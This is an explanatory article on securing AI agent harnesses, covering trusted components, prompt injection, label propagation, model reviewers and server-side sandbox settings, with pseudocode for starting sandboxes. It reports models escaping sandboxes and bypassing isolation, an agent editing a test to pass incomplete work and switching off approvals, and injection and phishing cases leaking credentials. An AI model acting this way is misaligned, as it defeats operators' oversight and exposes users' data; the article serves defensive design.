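# Trusted harness code, server-side runtime settings and tool-argument checks in AI agents

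## What an agent harness does and who can influence its inputs

An agent harness is the program around a language model that turns the model's requests into actions. On its own, a language model only takes in a context, which may hold instructions, a conversation and documents, and returns text. To let the model read a file, run a program or open a web page, the harness sends it the context, reads the reply, carries out what the reply asks for and feeds the result back, repeating these steps until the task is finished. The model and harness together make up an agent. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are widely used harnesses for programming work.

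The term "agent harness" is new, and Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) note in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that it has no settled definition. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) gives the most usable one, with four conditions that a system must meet while the task is running. It needs a loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation; tools that let the model perceive and change something outside itself; some management of what enters and leaves the model's context; and at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys. An evaluation harness, such as the one that scores models on the SWE-bench programming tests, is different because it runs after the agent has finished. The harness can also affect performance considerably. Gertler and colleagues cite a 50-task programming benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness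 and 12% in another.

A *tool call* is a structured request from the model that gives a tool's name and arguments. The harness may or may not execute it. A *sandbox* is the restricted environment, such as a container, a virtual machine or a confined process, in which code runs at the model's direction. The *caller* is the application, user or agent that asks a harness or sandbox service to start or run something. The *operator* is the party that runs the service and is responsible for its policy. One person may be both caller and operator on a laptop, but in a hosted product they are usually unrelated parties.

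### One request from start to finish

Suppose an analyst at a retailer uploads a sales spreadsheet to an in-house assistant and asks which region did worst last quarter, and why. The analyst wrote the question, and the application can identify her because she logged in. But a colleague or a supplier may have filled in some of the spreadsheet's cells, and she may never have read them.

The application, acting as caller, now requests a sandbox for the analysis. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, the documentation for a toolkit still in beta, shows that such a request can specify the files and code repositories to copy in, the outside storage to mount, the environment variables, the operating-system accounts, and the provider that will host the sandbox. If the provider is Docker, a common container system, the request can also name the image, which is the packaged filesystem from which the container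 starts. Some of these fields determine how strong the isolation is. Normally the application's developer writes the values, but if the developer's code copies a field from the analyst's message or from earlier model output, the analyst or the model sets that value.

Next the harness assembles the prompt, the full text the model reads. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this step for OpenAI's harness. The prompt contains definitions of the available tools, some built in and some from servers the user has connected, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to outside tools. It also contains general instructions, a description of the sandbox's permissions, further instructions gathered from several places, a note of the current directory, and finally the user's message. So several parties have written parts of the prompt before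 the model does anything. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) gives the example of AGENTS.md, an instruction file that coding agents load automatically and that any contributor to the repository can edit.

Each item in Codex's prompt has a role. From highest to lowest priority, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. This order guides how much weight the model gives each item, but the model may not follow it. Bouras and colleagues cite studies in which attacks succeeded despite prompts that set out such a hierarchy.

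The model replies with a tool call. In Bolin's example, the tool is a shell, and the arguments are a command that prints a file and the directory in which to run it. For the analyst, the argument might be a short Python script that totals sales by region. The model supplied all these values, and anyone whose text was in the prompt could have influenced them. The call is still only text in an agreed format, so nothing has run yet.

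The harness then checks the call against its rules, and runs it, refuses it or asks a person. The operator wrote most of the rules, and the analyst may have added standing approvals. The model should have no influence over them, though this takes some care to arrange. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) catalogues design decisions drawn largely from building one desktop harness. It requires that an "always allow" choice be saved in a file that the model cannot write to in any mode. It also lists less obvious ways the model could influence the harness's decision, such as a call whose description claims that someone has already approved it.

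If the check passes, the sandbox runs the command and returns the output, and the harness appends that output to the prompt and queries the model again. The output can contain text from anything the program accessed, such as a comment in a spreadsheet cell, an error message from an installed package, or a web page on regional retail trends. The cycle ends when the model returns a message to the user instead of a tool call. Bolin notes that an agent may have made hundreds of calls by then. Text from an early result can shape the arguments of much later tool calls, when people may no longer remember where it came from.

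### Four sources of input

The values in this example have four kinds of origin, and the harness should not treat them alike.

Operator code and policy come first. They consist of the harness itself, its rules, and the sandbox defaults. If an attacker can change these, no check further down will stop the attack.

Authenticated caller input is harder to classify as trusted or untrusted. A login establishes who sent a request, but not whether the sender wrote or understood the text. In February 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a researcher in an internal security exercise phished an employee into running Claude Code on a prompt that looked like routine setup work but contained a request to send out the employee's cloud credentials. Claude complied in 24 of 25 repetitions. Researchers differ on how far to trust user input. Bouras and colleagues count the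 user's request as trusted, alongside the developer's system prompt and the user's private settings, whereas Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, places user input outside the trusted components. Much of the disagreement comes from the setting. Bouras and colleagues consider a developer who starts a session on her own project and is entitled to decide what happens to her own files. A customer of a shared service is likewise entitled to decide what happens to his own data, but not to the operator's machines or another customer's records.

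Model output is the third source. Joshi calls it "a request, not a decision", and the same view recurs in the design literature. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026) calls a model's plan an untrusted request for authority, so a plan that names a forbidden operation is rejected and never leads to wider permissions.

The last source is everything the model reads while it works. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026), a test suite for coding agents, counts repository files, instruction and skill files, tool interfaces, stored memory and outside services among the routes an adversary can use to reach the loop. Joshi adds messages from other agents. Material is categorized by who can write it, whatever its format. Any contributor to a project can edit its settings file, even though the file looks like policy. Anthropic learned this from vulnerability reports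 received between mid-2025 and January 2026. Claude Code read a project's settings at startup, before asking the user whether to trust the folder, so a command a stranger had placed there could run before the user agreed to anything. The fix was to read project settings only after the user accepts.

By the time a value reaches a check, it is often impossible to tell whether it is model output or the material that output was based on. The term *model-influenced input* covers both. It means any value that the model wrote or could have caused to be written, including tool arguments, generated files, and fields that an application forwards from the model's output.

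### Prompt injection, and why a value stays untrusted

Prompt injection is text in the model's input that causes it to follow an attacker's instructions. Dehghantanha distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker's words arrive as the user's input, from indirect injection, where they are in a web page, email or document that the agent retrieves. In the analyst's case, a page about regional retail might include a sentence with instructions for AI assistants to post any sales figures they hold to some address. The attack is possible because instructions and data reach the model as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them.

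Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. With 100 attempts, each adapted to what had failed before, the figure was 5 to 6%. An attacker who can keep editing a web page is closer to the second case. Vetting the tool that fetches the page does not help much, since an approved, malware-free connector to a code-hosting site will still deliver a README file that contains malicious instructions into the context.

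It is tempting to think that the model launders what it reads: the page was hostile, but the Python script is the model's own work. Research on information-flow control, the practice of attaching labels to data and tracking them through a program, explains why this is wrong. In the basic scheme of *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), every message carries a label, and whatever the model produces takes the combined label of all the messages and tool declarations it was given. Take just two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, and write ⊔ for combining them. The rules are

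T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U.

The operator's instructions and the analyst's question are trusted, but the web page is untrusted, so the combination of all three is untrusted. The tool name and every argument in the model's next call are then untrusted too, even an argument that seems to come straight from the analyst's question. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between requests, applies this rule to summaries, so a summary of an untrusted email is untrusted. It also applies the rule to choices, so a step is untrusted if an untrusted value determined whether it ran, even if the step contains none of the source's text.

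This labels too much as untrusted, since most web pages are harmless and most of the script does not derive from them. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) uses a narrower definition, under which a label passes to a new value only if the old content causally contributed to it, and attaches a confidence score to each label. That is closer to what one wants to know, but nobody can yet reliably identify such causes in a model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that for now one can only assume the combined label, and concedes that every piece of data soon carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. A harness that refused all untrusted calls would stop working after the first web page. It therefore has to accept some untrusted requests on grounds that do not depend on the model, such as a rule the operator fixed in advance or a person's approval.

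Saving a value to disk does not make it trustworthy either. This does the most damage in configuration files, because the program that later reads them treats their values as deliberate choices. Bouras and colleagues mention a 2025 vulnerability in the code editor Cursor, in which injected text led the agent to create a configuration file for MCP servers, and the attacker's code eventually ran on the machine. Memory files pose a slower version of this problem since, as Anthropic warns, an injection saved in one is reloaded every time the agent starts. Configuration can also drift without an attacker. Gertler and colleagues describe an agent that makes three changes, each of which might pass as maintenance: it edits a test to accept incomplete work, then gives a new tool write access, then turns off the approval requirement for that tool.

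### The model may request anything

It is therefore sensible to assume that the model may request anything, by error or under an attacker's influence, and to ask what the surrounding code would permit. Dehghantanha says operators must assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. Anthropic says that, with no attacker involved, its models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task they had been given. According to Gertler and colleagues, OpenAI reported that in July 2026 its models bypassed isolation controls during internal cybersecurity evaluations and compromised both OpenAI's research infrastructure and other organisations' systems.

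The code around the model is designed as if the model will make bad requests, although models mostly do what their users want. This way, the operator does not need to work out why a bad request was made. For example, credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the cause is a careless user, an unexpected action by the model or a hostile web page. Under the same assumption, *AGATE* (2026), a design for a checking layer inside the harness, does not treat the model's statement that an action is safe or approved as security evidence.

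Two decisions determine what the surrounding code permits: how to build the sandbox and which calls to carry out. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an account of its hosted agent service, describes a separate interface for each. `provision({resources})` creates an execution environment, and `execute(name, input)` carries out a call and returns a string. Gertler and colleagues explain that the two are worth keeping apart because they fail independently. A perfectly isolated process can still destroy the only copy of the analyst's work inside its own workspace, and no approval rule can restrain a process that has already escaped the sandbox.

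Neither decision can replace the other, because each covers cases the other misses. Bolin writes that Codex's sandbox applies only to its own shell tool and that tools from MCP servers must enforce their own limits, so a call to one of them can do harm that the sandbox does not prevent. Conversely, an approved command can run other people's code. Bouras and colleagues give the example of pytest, a program for running tests, which loads the project's own modules as it starts. The harness checks only the pytest command, and those modules can then act without another tool call, so only the sandbox limits what they do.

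The two decisions also often happen at different times. The caller often requests the sandbox before the model has read anything, and in OpenAI's toolkit, an agent's added capabilities cannot change the accounts, environment variables or mounts of a sandbox that is already running. In Anthropic's service, however, the harness creates a container only when a tool call needs one. By then the model may have read many web pages, so any part of the request for a new sandbox that comes from the model is as untrusted as the command that will run inside it.

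## Which parts of a harness must be trusted

If the model may request anything, some other part of the system has to stop the bad requests. The *trusted computing base* is the set of components whose failure or compromise would break a security guarantee. Everyone who relies on the guarantee depends on these components, whether or not they deserve trust, so operators want the base to be small. The main ideas for deciding what belongs in it come from work on shared computers in the 1970s and 1980s.

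### Three arguments from shared computers

A panel advising the US Air Force considered how people with different security clearances could share one computer. Its report, Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), assumed a malicious user who could write and run programs on the machine. Designers of existing systems had not expected deliberate attacks, so they had built controls to contain accidents. The panel wanted to control each user and the parts of the operating system that act on a user's behalf. It proposed the *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach protected data. *Kairos* (2026), a design for controlling agents, restates the three requirements: a reference monitor must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to validate.

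A model with a shell tool is in the position of Anderson's malicious user, even if it is not malicious, because it too can write and run programs. The requirement that the monitor always be invoked is easy to miss. A harness may check every call to its email tool and still leave the mail password in an environment variable, where a Python script can read it and send mail unchecked. If the harness keeps its permissions file in the folder the agent edits, the agent can tamper with it. The monitor must also be small enough to analyze, because testing cannot replace analysis. Anderson discusses "tiger teams", groups who try to break into a system, and points out that the system's security is still unknown if they fail. Likewise, a red-team exercise that finds no way past a harness does not show that the harness is secure.

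*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles, two of which matter most here. *Complete mediation* means the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. *Least privilege* means every program and user works with only the privileges the job requires.

Complete mediation requires a check every time a tool is used, so a single blanket approval is not enough. *AGATE* ties each approval to a session, the exact arguments, an expiry time and a number of uses, so a changed recipient needs a new approval. The principle also affects where the check should be. In *Agent libOS*, Zhang (2026) describes a runtime for long-lived agents that can write their own tools. He argues that a confirmation prompt around a tool is insufficient, and that the check belongs at the operation that accesses the file or network. Otherwise,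 a new tool could reach the same file without triggering the prompt.

Least privilege applies inside the harness as well as in the sandbox. The code that assembles the prompt, for instance, has no need of the mail password. Where several parties set permissions, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, a proposed operating-system layer for agents, take the intersection:

S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx

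Here S_dev is the most the developer allows, S_ops is what the operator grants, and S_ctx is what the current context permits. Suppose the developer of the analyst's assistant allows it to read files, write files and send email, the operator allows reading and writing, and the context allows only reading. The agent can then only read, because reading is the only action all three allow. If the three sets were combined by union instead, the agent could do everything the most permissive setting allows, including sending email.

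The last argument comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to update a system billing file, and users could name a file to receive its debugging output. In the attack, as described in teaching slides on the paper, a user names the billing file as the debugging file. The operating system confirms that the compiler may write to that file, and the debugging output overwrites the bills. The compiler had authority from both the user and the system, and the check did not distinguish between them.

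A harness is this kind of deputy for the model. Suppose the retailer's assistant runs under an account that can read payroll files, which the analyst may not see, and the model's tool call contains the path to one. If the harness checks only whether its own account may read the file, it will allow the call. It should check whether the analyst may read the file. If the harness saves reports to any path the model gives, a report can also overwrite the harness's own permissions file. In both cases the harness works as written, and nobody has broken into it.

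### A test for trusted components

These arguments suggest a test: an operator must trust a component if changing it could widen what the model can cause. To make this more precise, let E(H) be the set of effects that harness H would allow for at least one possible sequence of model outputs. Replace one component c with any alternative c′ and leave everything else as it was. The component is in the trusted base if

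E(H[c → c′]) ⊈ E(H) for some c′,

that is, if some replacement allows an effect that was previously impossible.

E(H) already covers every possible output, so replacing the model or rewriting text that only the model reads adds nothing to it. A worse model makes bad requests more likely, but the test is about which requests would succeed.

| Component | What a change could do | In the trusted base? |
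|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher, which runs the function named in a call | Skip the check or run another function | Yes |
| Argument checker | Accept a forbidden path or recipient | Yes |
| Policy store | Permit what the operator forbade | Yes |
| Template store, which holds the operator's sandbox definitions | Start a sandbox with the host's disk mounted | Yes |
| Credential broker, which holds keys and attaches them to permitted requests | Use a more powerful key or send one to the wrong service | Yes |
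| Approval channel | Report consent that nobody gave | Yes |
| Audit log | Hide past actions or reset a count | Only if decisions depend on it, or the operator guarantees the record |
| System prompt | Change what the model requests | No |
| Tool descriptions | Change what the model requests | No, unless code treats them as rules |
| Project instruction files | Change what the model requests | No, unless code treats them as rules |
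| Model | Change what it requests | No |

Whether the audit log must be trusted depends on what it is used for. In Zhang's design, records document why the runtime allowed an action but can never authorise one, so a forged record does not let a call through. *AGATE* keeps a ledger of how many uses each approval has left, so a model that could edit the ledger could use an approval more times than was allowed. Some operators also promise their customers an accurate record of what the agent did. For that guarantee, the log must be trusted even if no decision depends on it.

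Tool descriptions and project files are outside the trusted base only if the harness does nothing with them except pass them to the model as text. AgentKernel calculates a tool's permissions partly from a manifest in which the tool's maker declares the files and network access the tool needs. Anyone who can edit the manifest can therefore change those permissions, up to the limit set for the agent as a whole. Zou and colleagues leave open how to check a manifest against the tool's real behaviour. Project settings were also part of the trusted base when Claude Code used to act on them before the user had accepted the folder, whereas an AGENTS.md file is outside it because it only advises the model.

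A runtime can read such files without trusting them. Zhang's runtime starts each agent from an "image", his term for a definition of the agent's instructions, tools and other starting conditions. An ordinary image can list the permissions it requires, but the runtime treats the list as information for the host to review and grants nothing because of it. He can therefore leave image definitions supplied by the workspace out of his trusted base.

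More of the approval channel must be trusted than one might expect. Zhang counts the human operator among the trusted parts whenever the runtime accepts that person's approval. If the optional graphical interface is on, he also counts the entire interface program and its third-party dependencies, because this code can reach the controls meant for the operator. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting agents' long-term memory, requires an authenticated channel that distinguishes typed commands from pasted text and tool output.

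### Why published lists differ

Dehghantanha gives the most inclusive list relative to this test: the model weights and system prompt, the sandboxes and validators that control tool execution, the stores of secrets, and the pipeline that indexes an organisation's private documents. In the same survey, Dehghantanha calls the model an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs validation. These positions are compatible because trusting a component can mean relying on its integrity or accepting its output without checks. An operator can protect the weights from tampering, since a poisoned model would behave worse, and still check every call the model makes.

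The survey also defines failure more broadly. It considers attacks by insiders with access to the prompts and by suppliers who poison a model before delivery, and it counts wrong answers and breaches of safety rules as harms. A changed system prompt can cause those harms without any forbidden tool call. The test above covers only effects that the harness should prevent, so it excludes the prompt.

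In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) take nearly the opposite approach. The trusted base of their design, Trinity, has five parts: a parser for the model's proposed actions, a policy engine, a component that labels information and checks where it flows, adapters that turn permitted actions into real tool calls, and an append-only log. None of these parts may use a language model. They assume an attacker can influence documents and web pages but cannot alter the control code. They guarantee that the system never executes an action its policy denies, but not that permitted actions are harmless. For example, a user who may send email can still send something harmful.

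According to the paper's theorem, no sequence of model outputs can cause a denied action to run if the gate is correct and every action passes through it. This follows almost directly from the definitions. The hard part is building such a gate, and the paper proposes targets for testing one but reports no results.

AgentKernel protects against more attacks, including malicious tools and agents that impersonate one another, so its trusted base needs more parts. It contains a remote registry that signs agents' identities, a local security service, three adapters for reaching models, tools and storage, a Linux kernel mechanism that restricts tools as they run, and the cryptography these rely on. The formal list omits the language-model classifiers that filter content and judge some tool calls, but Zou and colleagues say in their discussion of limitations that the base includes them and that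 this is a weakness. They also concede that the base is large and that they have not minimised it.

Some lists of trusted parts differ only in how many underlying layers they include. Zhang includes the Python interpreter, the storage system and the host operating system. Bhattarai and Vu mention none of these, but Trinity's gate would also fail if someone took over the machine it runs on. *AGATE* is the most explicit about such dependencies. It adds a checking layer to three existing harnesses without changing their code. Its trusted base includes its own checking code, adapters, policy declarations and stored state, along with the parts of the host harness on which these rely: the hook that intercepts calls, the genuine delivery of approvals, and the access controls on policy and state. A short list is weak evidence that a design depends on little, since, as *AGATE* points out, leaving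 the rest of the harness off the list does not remove these dependencies.

*AGATE* also shows that who can approve an action depends on which attacker the system must defend against. The user's approval is useful evidence when an outsider has planted text in a document, but it is worthless when the user is a dishonest employee. An operator can therefore configure *AGATE* to accept only the operator's own declarations. This separation between user and operator does not apply on a personal laptop, where they are the same person.

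### Should a model be allowed to approve actions?

A rule can allow the analyst's assistant to email colleagues, but it cannot easily check whether a particular email is what she wanted. A second model can review the call. AgentKernel applies deterministic rules first, then uses a small model to check whether calls that are ambiguous or could have serious consequences fit the user's stated goal. The model may request confirmation from a person.

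The best argument for such a reviewer is that rules leave a gap. Bhattarai and Vu accept that gates are very hard to design, and that conservative policies will sometimes block legitimate work. *AGATE* decides without a language model. In its experiments, six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios still contained refusals, and rewriting a parameter evaded one of its checks. Operators who find that strict rules block ordinary work are likely to loosen them. A reviewer that catches most bad calls may then be better than a loose rule alone.

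By contrast, Bhattarai and Vu argue that a learned filter cannot give a guarantee if trusted instructions and untrusted content reach it in the same stream. They reason that the filter's decision depends only on the content, some of which the attacker writes, so some text will get past it with non-zero probability. They offer only a proof sketch, which largely assumes that attackers can cross any learned boundary. But their conclusion is plausible, and they accept that filters can make attacks less frequent. They consider even a 5% success rate too high when one successful attack can leak credentials.

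Both models could also fail together, because text that works against the agent may also work against the reviewer. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that it is not yet known how well their classifiers resist attack in this kind of work.

I think much of this disagreement depends on what the reviewer's verdict can do.

 

Let R be the calls that the rules permit outright, A the calls they refer for review, and V the calls the reviewer approves. If the reviewer can only veto, the harness runs R ∩ V, so nothing outside R runs however badly the reviewer performs. By the test above, the reviewer is still part of the trusted base if it blocks anything in R, because a replacement that approved everything would let those calls through. If the reviewer can approve referred calls, the harness runs R ∪ (A ∩ V), and an attacker who fools the reviewer can get any call in A through. AgentKernel's reviewer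 can approve referred calls, so its mistakes can let through calls that the rules alone would not permit. Zou and colleagues are right to count it as trusted, although the kernel restrictions still limit what an approved tool can do.

A model reviewer's veto is safe only if the operator would accept the rules without it. An operator who loosens the rules because the reviewer can veto calls depends on the reviewer to stop everything the rules no longer block. It is sensible to use the model for additional refusals and have a person decide the calls that the rules refer for review, at least where a mistake would be serious.

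### Separating a small core from a large harness

Real harnesses are large programs, and verifying one may seem hopeless. Gertler and colleagues divide the harness into eight components by function, and note that implementations may combine or distribute them differently. A checker embedded in such a program is hard to analyse, and any program update could affect it.

Most of a harness does not need to be trusted. Code that formats prompts, shortens old conversations or displays progress does not need to authorise anything. Weissman's *Security Controls In The ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System* describes an IBM mainframe system built this way, with the security mechanism isolated so that people could check it for correctness and completeness.

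*Kairos* applies the idea to agents. It puts the model, tools, memory and any processes they start inside an isolation boundary, with a few channels to the outside for files, network traffic and control. A monitor outside the boundary examines each effect before it becomes irreversible, and any effect it rejects never becomes visible outside. The trusted base consists of the isolation layer, the monitor and the host. The monitor checks effects the same way whether they come from a tool call or a script, so it also covers the project code that pytest loads after the harness has approved the command.

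The drawback of a small core is that it has less information. It may detect a file being sent to a mail server but have no way to tell whether the analyst asked to send it. Zou and colleagues make a similar point about controls on system calls, which cannot distinguish a file write based on sound reasoning from one based on a poisoned memory. The rest of the harness could supply the missing context, but the core cannot rely on it, because that code is now untrusted. If decisions depend on who the user is or what she approved, the core needs its own authenticated source for that information, which makes it larger, though still much smaller than the whole harness.

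The separation also has to withstand hostile code. Zou and colleagues criticise Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit because its policy engine is a library inside the agent's own process. They are promoting a rival design, but they quote the toolkit's description of itself as "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation". Any code running in that process, including plugins and generated tools, could alter the policy, skip the check or call a tool directly. Model output cannot do this while it remains text.

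Where such code runs, the checker should have its own process and operating-system account, because processes under the same account can often change each other's files. A separate machine protects the checker better, because an attacker who takes over the agent's operating system does not automatically control the checker's.

The model must also be unable to write to the policy, the templates or any log that affects decisions. In *L3M* (2026), for example, ordinary agents cannot write to the settings or ledger. Blocking writes from the sandbox is not enough if the harness has its own file tool that runs with the operator's authority. The model could write to the protected files through that tool, as Hardy's user did through the compiler, so the tool's account needs the same restriction.

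Finally, the agent must have no other route to the resources that the core protects. Leftover credentials and direct connections to tools would both let it avoid the check, and Zou and colleagues leave their removal to whoever deploys the system. If untrusted code can request a new sandbox container with the policy directory mounted and writable, the separate process no longer protects the policy, so the core must also control how sandboxes are built.

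## Why the server should choose runtime, identity, image, mounts and privileges

A sandbox limits what model-directed code can do only if it is set up properly. Before the code runs, someone must choose the *runtime settings*: the runtime (the software that isolates the code), the identity the code acts under, the image it starts from, the parts of the host it can access, the networks it can reach and the privileges it holds. A bad choice can give the code control of the host even if it never escapes the sandbox.

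Docker's *daemon*, the background program that starts containers, normally runs as root, the account with full control of the machine. Anyone who can send it requests can ask for a container in which the host's whole disk appears as a folder, and programs in that container can change the host's files without restriction. Docker's documentation therefore says that only trusted users should control the daemon, and that a web server that creates containers on request must check the parameters especially carefully. The same applies to a harness that passes a model's sandbox requests to Docker.

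Operators usually address this by keeping a set of *templates*, each defining a sandbox's image, runtime, identity, mounts and privileges. The caller names a template and may also set a few parameters, and *template resolution* turns these into the complete settings. Resolution should happen on the server because neither the caller nor the model can change the code or the templates there.

### What each setting can give away

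Many examples here come from Kubernetes, a system for running containers across a group of machines called a *cluster*. Each machine is a *node*, and Kubernetes starts containers in small groups called *pods*.

The server should choose the runtime because the runtime determines how strongly the sandbox separates code from the host, and a caller allowed to choose could pick the weakest one. Ordinary containers all use the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system that gives each agent job its own virtual machine, points out that a kernel bug in one container is therefore a bug in all of them. gVisor places a second kernel, running as an ordinary program, between the code and the host. Kata Containers and Firecracker start a small virtual machine, or micro-VM, with its own kernel.

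The gap between containers and micro-VMs matters more as people find kernel flaws faster. According to Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries*, the security company Depthfirst counted 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published so far in 2026 and warned against treating containers as a security boundary. Depthfirst sells security, and its count includes flaws that code in a given container could never reach, but one reachable flaw can be enough for an escape. Micro-VMs can fail too. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* describes an escape through a flaw in the host kernel's networking code, which operators could fix only by patching and rebooting the host.

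A field that seems harmless can also change the runtime. CoreWeave, which rents out graphics processors (GPUs) in the cloud, says that GPU sandboxes on a customer's own cluster run without a virtual machine around them and should run only trusted code. A caller who requests a GPU there therefore also gets weaker isolation.

The server should choose which identity a sandbox runs as, because a caller who chooses it could gain access they shouldn't have. Kubernetes gives programs identities called *service accounts*, and a pod can hold a token that proves it runs as one. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that permission to create pods in a namespace, a named subdivision of the cluster, also grants the powers of every service account there, because a pod can run as any of them. Suppose the retailer's finance reports run under an account that can read payroll, in the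 same namespace as the analysts' sandboxes. A caller with no right to payroll could read it by requesting a sandbox that runs as that account, which would make the sandbox service Hardy's confused deputy. Most sandboxes don't need such an account. Agent Sandbox's *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)*, a set of rules from a Kubernetes project, rejects any sandbox that would receive a token automatically and blocks a second kind of mount that could supply one.

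The choice of image matters even though the sandbox already has to confine hostile code. An altered spreadsheet library in the image could corrupt the analyst's answer, or copy the analyst's data to any address the network rules allow. The container engine also has to unpack the image outside the sandbox, and Docker lists image loading as an input to which its daemon is potentially vulnerable.

Reviewing an image once is not enough if requests identify it by *tag*, a label such as `3.11`, because the registry that stores the image can later attach the tag to different code. A *digest* is a fingerprint computed from the image's contents, so Kubernetes runs the same code whenever it starts a container from that digest. Any flaws in that code also remain, so the operator has to replace the digest when a repaired image comes out.

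A mount makes a folder or device from elsewhere appear inside the sandbox. Mounting a single file can be as dangerous as mounting the host's whole disk. For example, programs send instructions to the Docker daemon through a file called the control socket. If that file is mounted, code in the sandbox can use it to request a second container with any settings. OSV's *GHSA-w235-x559-36mg* (2026), a database entry on the agent OpenClaw, lists such mounts alongside host networking and disabled filters as ways to reach the host's secrets. In Kubernetes, someone with permission to create *persistent volumes*, its objects for long-lived storage, can define one that points to a folder on the node. A check that looks for host folders only in the pod's own definition would miss it.

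Linux divides root's powers into *capabilities*, such as changing network settings. Privileged mode gives a container nearly all of them, along with access to the host's devices. Granting even one capability can be risky. Cybernews describes a kernel flaw, patched in July 2026, that let a user with system-wide network administration powers become root.

With host networking, the sandbox uses the node's own network connection. Code in the sandbox can reach services that accept connections only from the same machine. It can also reach the cloud provider's metadata server, which can issue credentials to the node. Network rules written for the sandbox may no longer apply. A related setting shares the host's process list, so code in the sandbox can see and signal programs outside it.

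Programs use system calls to get services from the kernel, and a *seccomp* filter blocks calls that ordinary programs rarely need. Without the filter, hostile code can attack more of the kernel. Leaving the setting blank can have the same effect as turning the filter off. Of the two stricter levels of Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards*, Baseline forbids only an explicit request for no filter, while Restricted also forbids leaving the setting blank.

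Many programs act on environment variables before running any of the user's code. Some variables send a program's web traffic through a chosen proxy, and others make Linux or Python load extra code at startup. If the sandbox holds a key to an outside service, redirected traffic could expose the key to a stranger. *Tracekit Box* reduces this danger by giving the virtual machine only a placeholder, which a proxy on the host machine replaces with the real key for destinations listed by exact name. Fixing the names of variables in the template, as well as their values, is also sensible, because a rule that protected only the template's existing variables would still admit a new one that loads code. By default, Agent Sandbox refuses requests that set any environment variables.

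Some settings are safe only in combination with others. Docker's *Templates* describes coding-agent sandboxes that run the agent's container in privileged mode inside a micro-VM, so the privileges apply to the virtual machine and not to the developer's laptop. Kubernetes likewise says that restricting privileges matters less when the runtime separates the workload from the host's kernel. If an operator allows privileged mode for this reason but also lets callers choose the runtime, a caller can switch to an ordinary container and get the same privileges over the host, even though each choice seemed harmless on its own.

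### Listing what is permitted

An *allowlist*, where the server accepts only listed values, is safer than a *denylist* of these hazards, because a denylist lets through every dangerous setting that its author did not think of. If an allowlist omits a harmless value, the server refuses it until a caller complains. Nobody is likely to report that a dangerous setting works.

The Kubernetes standards include rules that forbid specific settings and rules that allow only listed ones. Baseline forbids mounting host folders, while Restricted allows only eight kinds of storage volume. Baseline also forbids health checks that name a host, because the node would send a request to whatever address the pod's author chose. Kubernetes added this rule in version 1.34, so an operator who had copied an earlier list would have allowed such checks.

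An allowlist can still be too broad. One of the eight volume types that Restricted permits can carry a service-account token, so Agent Sandbox's policy checks the contents of volumes of that type. In CoreWeave's *Policy reference*, an empty list of permitted images allows every image, but an empty list of runtimes prevents the caller from choosing any. An administrator who deleted the last image from the list to block all images would instead allow them all. It is safer for an empty list to permit nothing, so that an operator who wants to allow everything must do so explicitly.

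### From a request to a running sandbox

The following procedure starts a sandbox from a request that can contain only three fields.

```
start_sandbox(connection, body):
    caller  = authenticate(connection)
    request = parse(body)
    refuse if request has any field except template, size, minutes

    template = templates.find(request.template)      # exact name only
    refuse if template is missing or caller may not use it
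    version  = template.current_version              # never edited once published

    limits = version.sizes.find(request.size)
    refuse if limits is missing
    refuse if request.minutes is not in version.time_limits

    settings = new SandboxSettings:
        runtime     = version.runtime
        image       = version.image_digest
        identity    = identity_for(caller, version)  # never read from body
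        mounts      = version.mounts
        network     = version.network
        environment = version.environment
        privileges  = version.privileges
        cpu, memory = limits
        deadline    = now + request.minutes

    refuse unless host_policy.permits(settings)      # separate code and rules
    record(caller, version, settings)
    sandbox = engine.start(settings)
    return new_random_handle(sandbox, owner = caller)
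```

Authentication comes first because the right to use a template and the sandbox's identity both depend on who is calling. In a hosted product, the connection may identify only the application and not the analyst, who is one of its thousands of users. The application then has to pass on proof of who she is, such as a signed token, because a user name in the request body does not prove identity. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a design for agents that manage Kubernetes clusters. It exchanges the user's token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent, and services permit only what both of them may do. The sandbox in the paper's example holds no service-account token of its own.

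The service should reject requests that contain unknown fields. If it ignores those fields, a request with `privileged: true` starts an ordinary sandbox today, but the same request might start a privileged one after an upgrade adds support for the field. Rejecting the request also helps honest callers notice misspelled field names. The service should return the same error for a missing template as for a forbidden one, so that callers cannot discover other customers' templates by guessing names.

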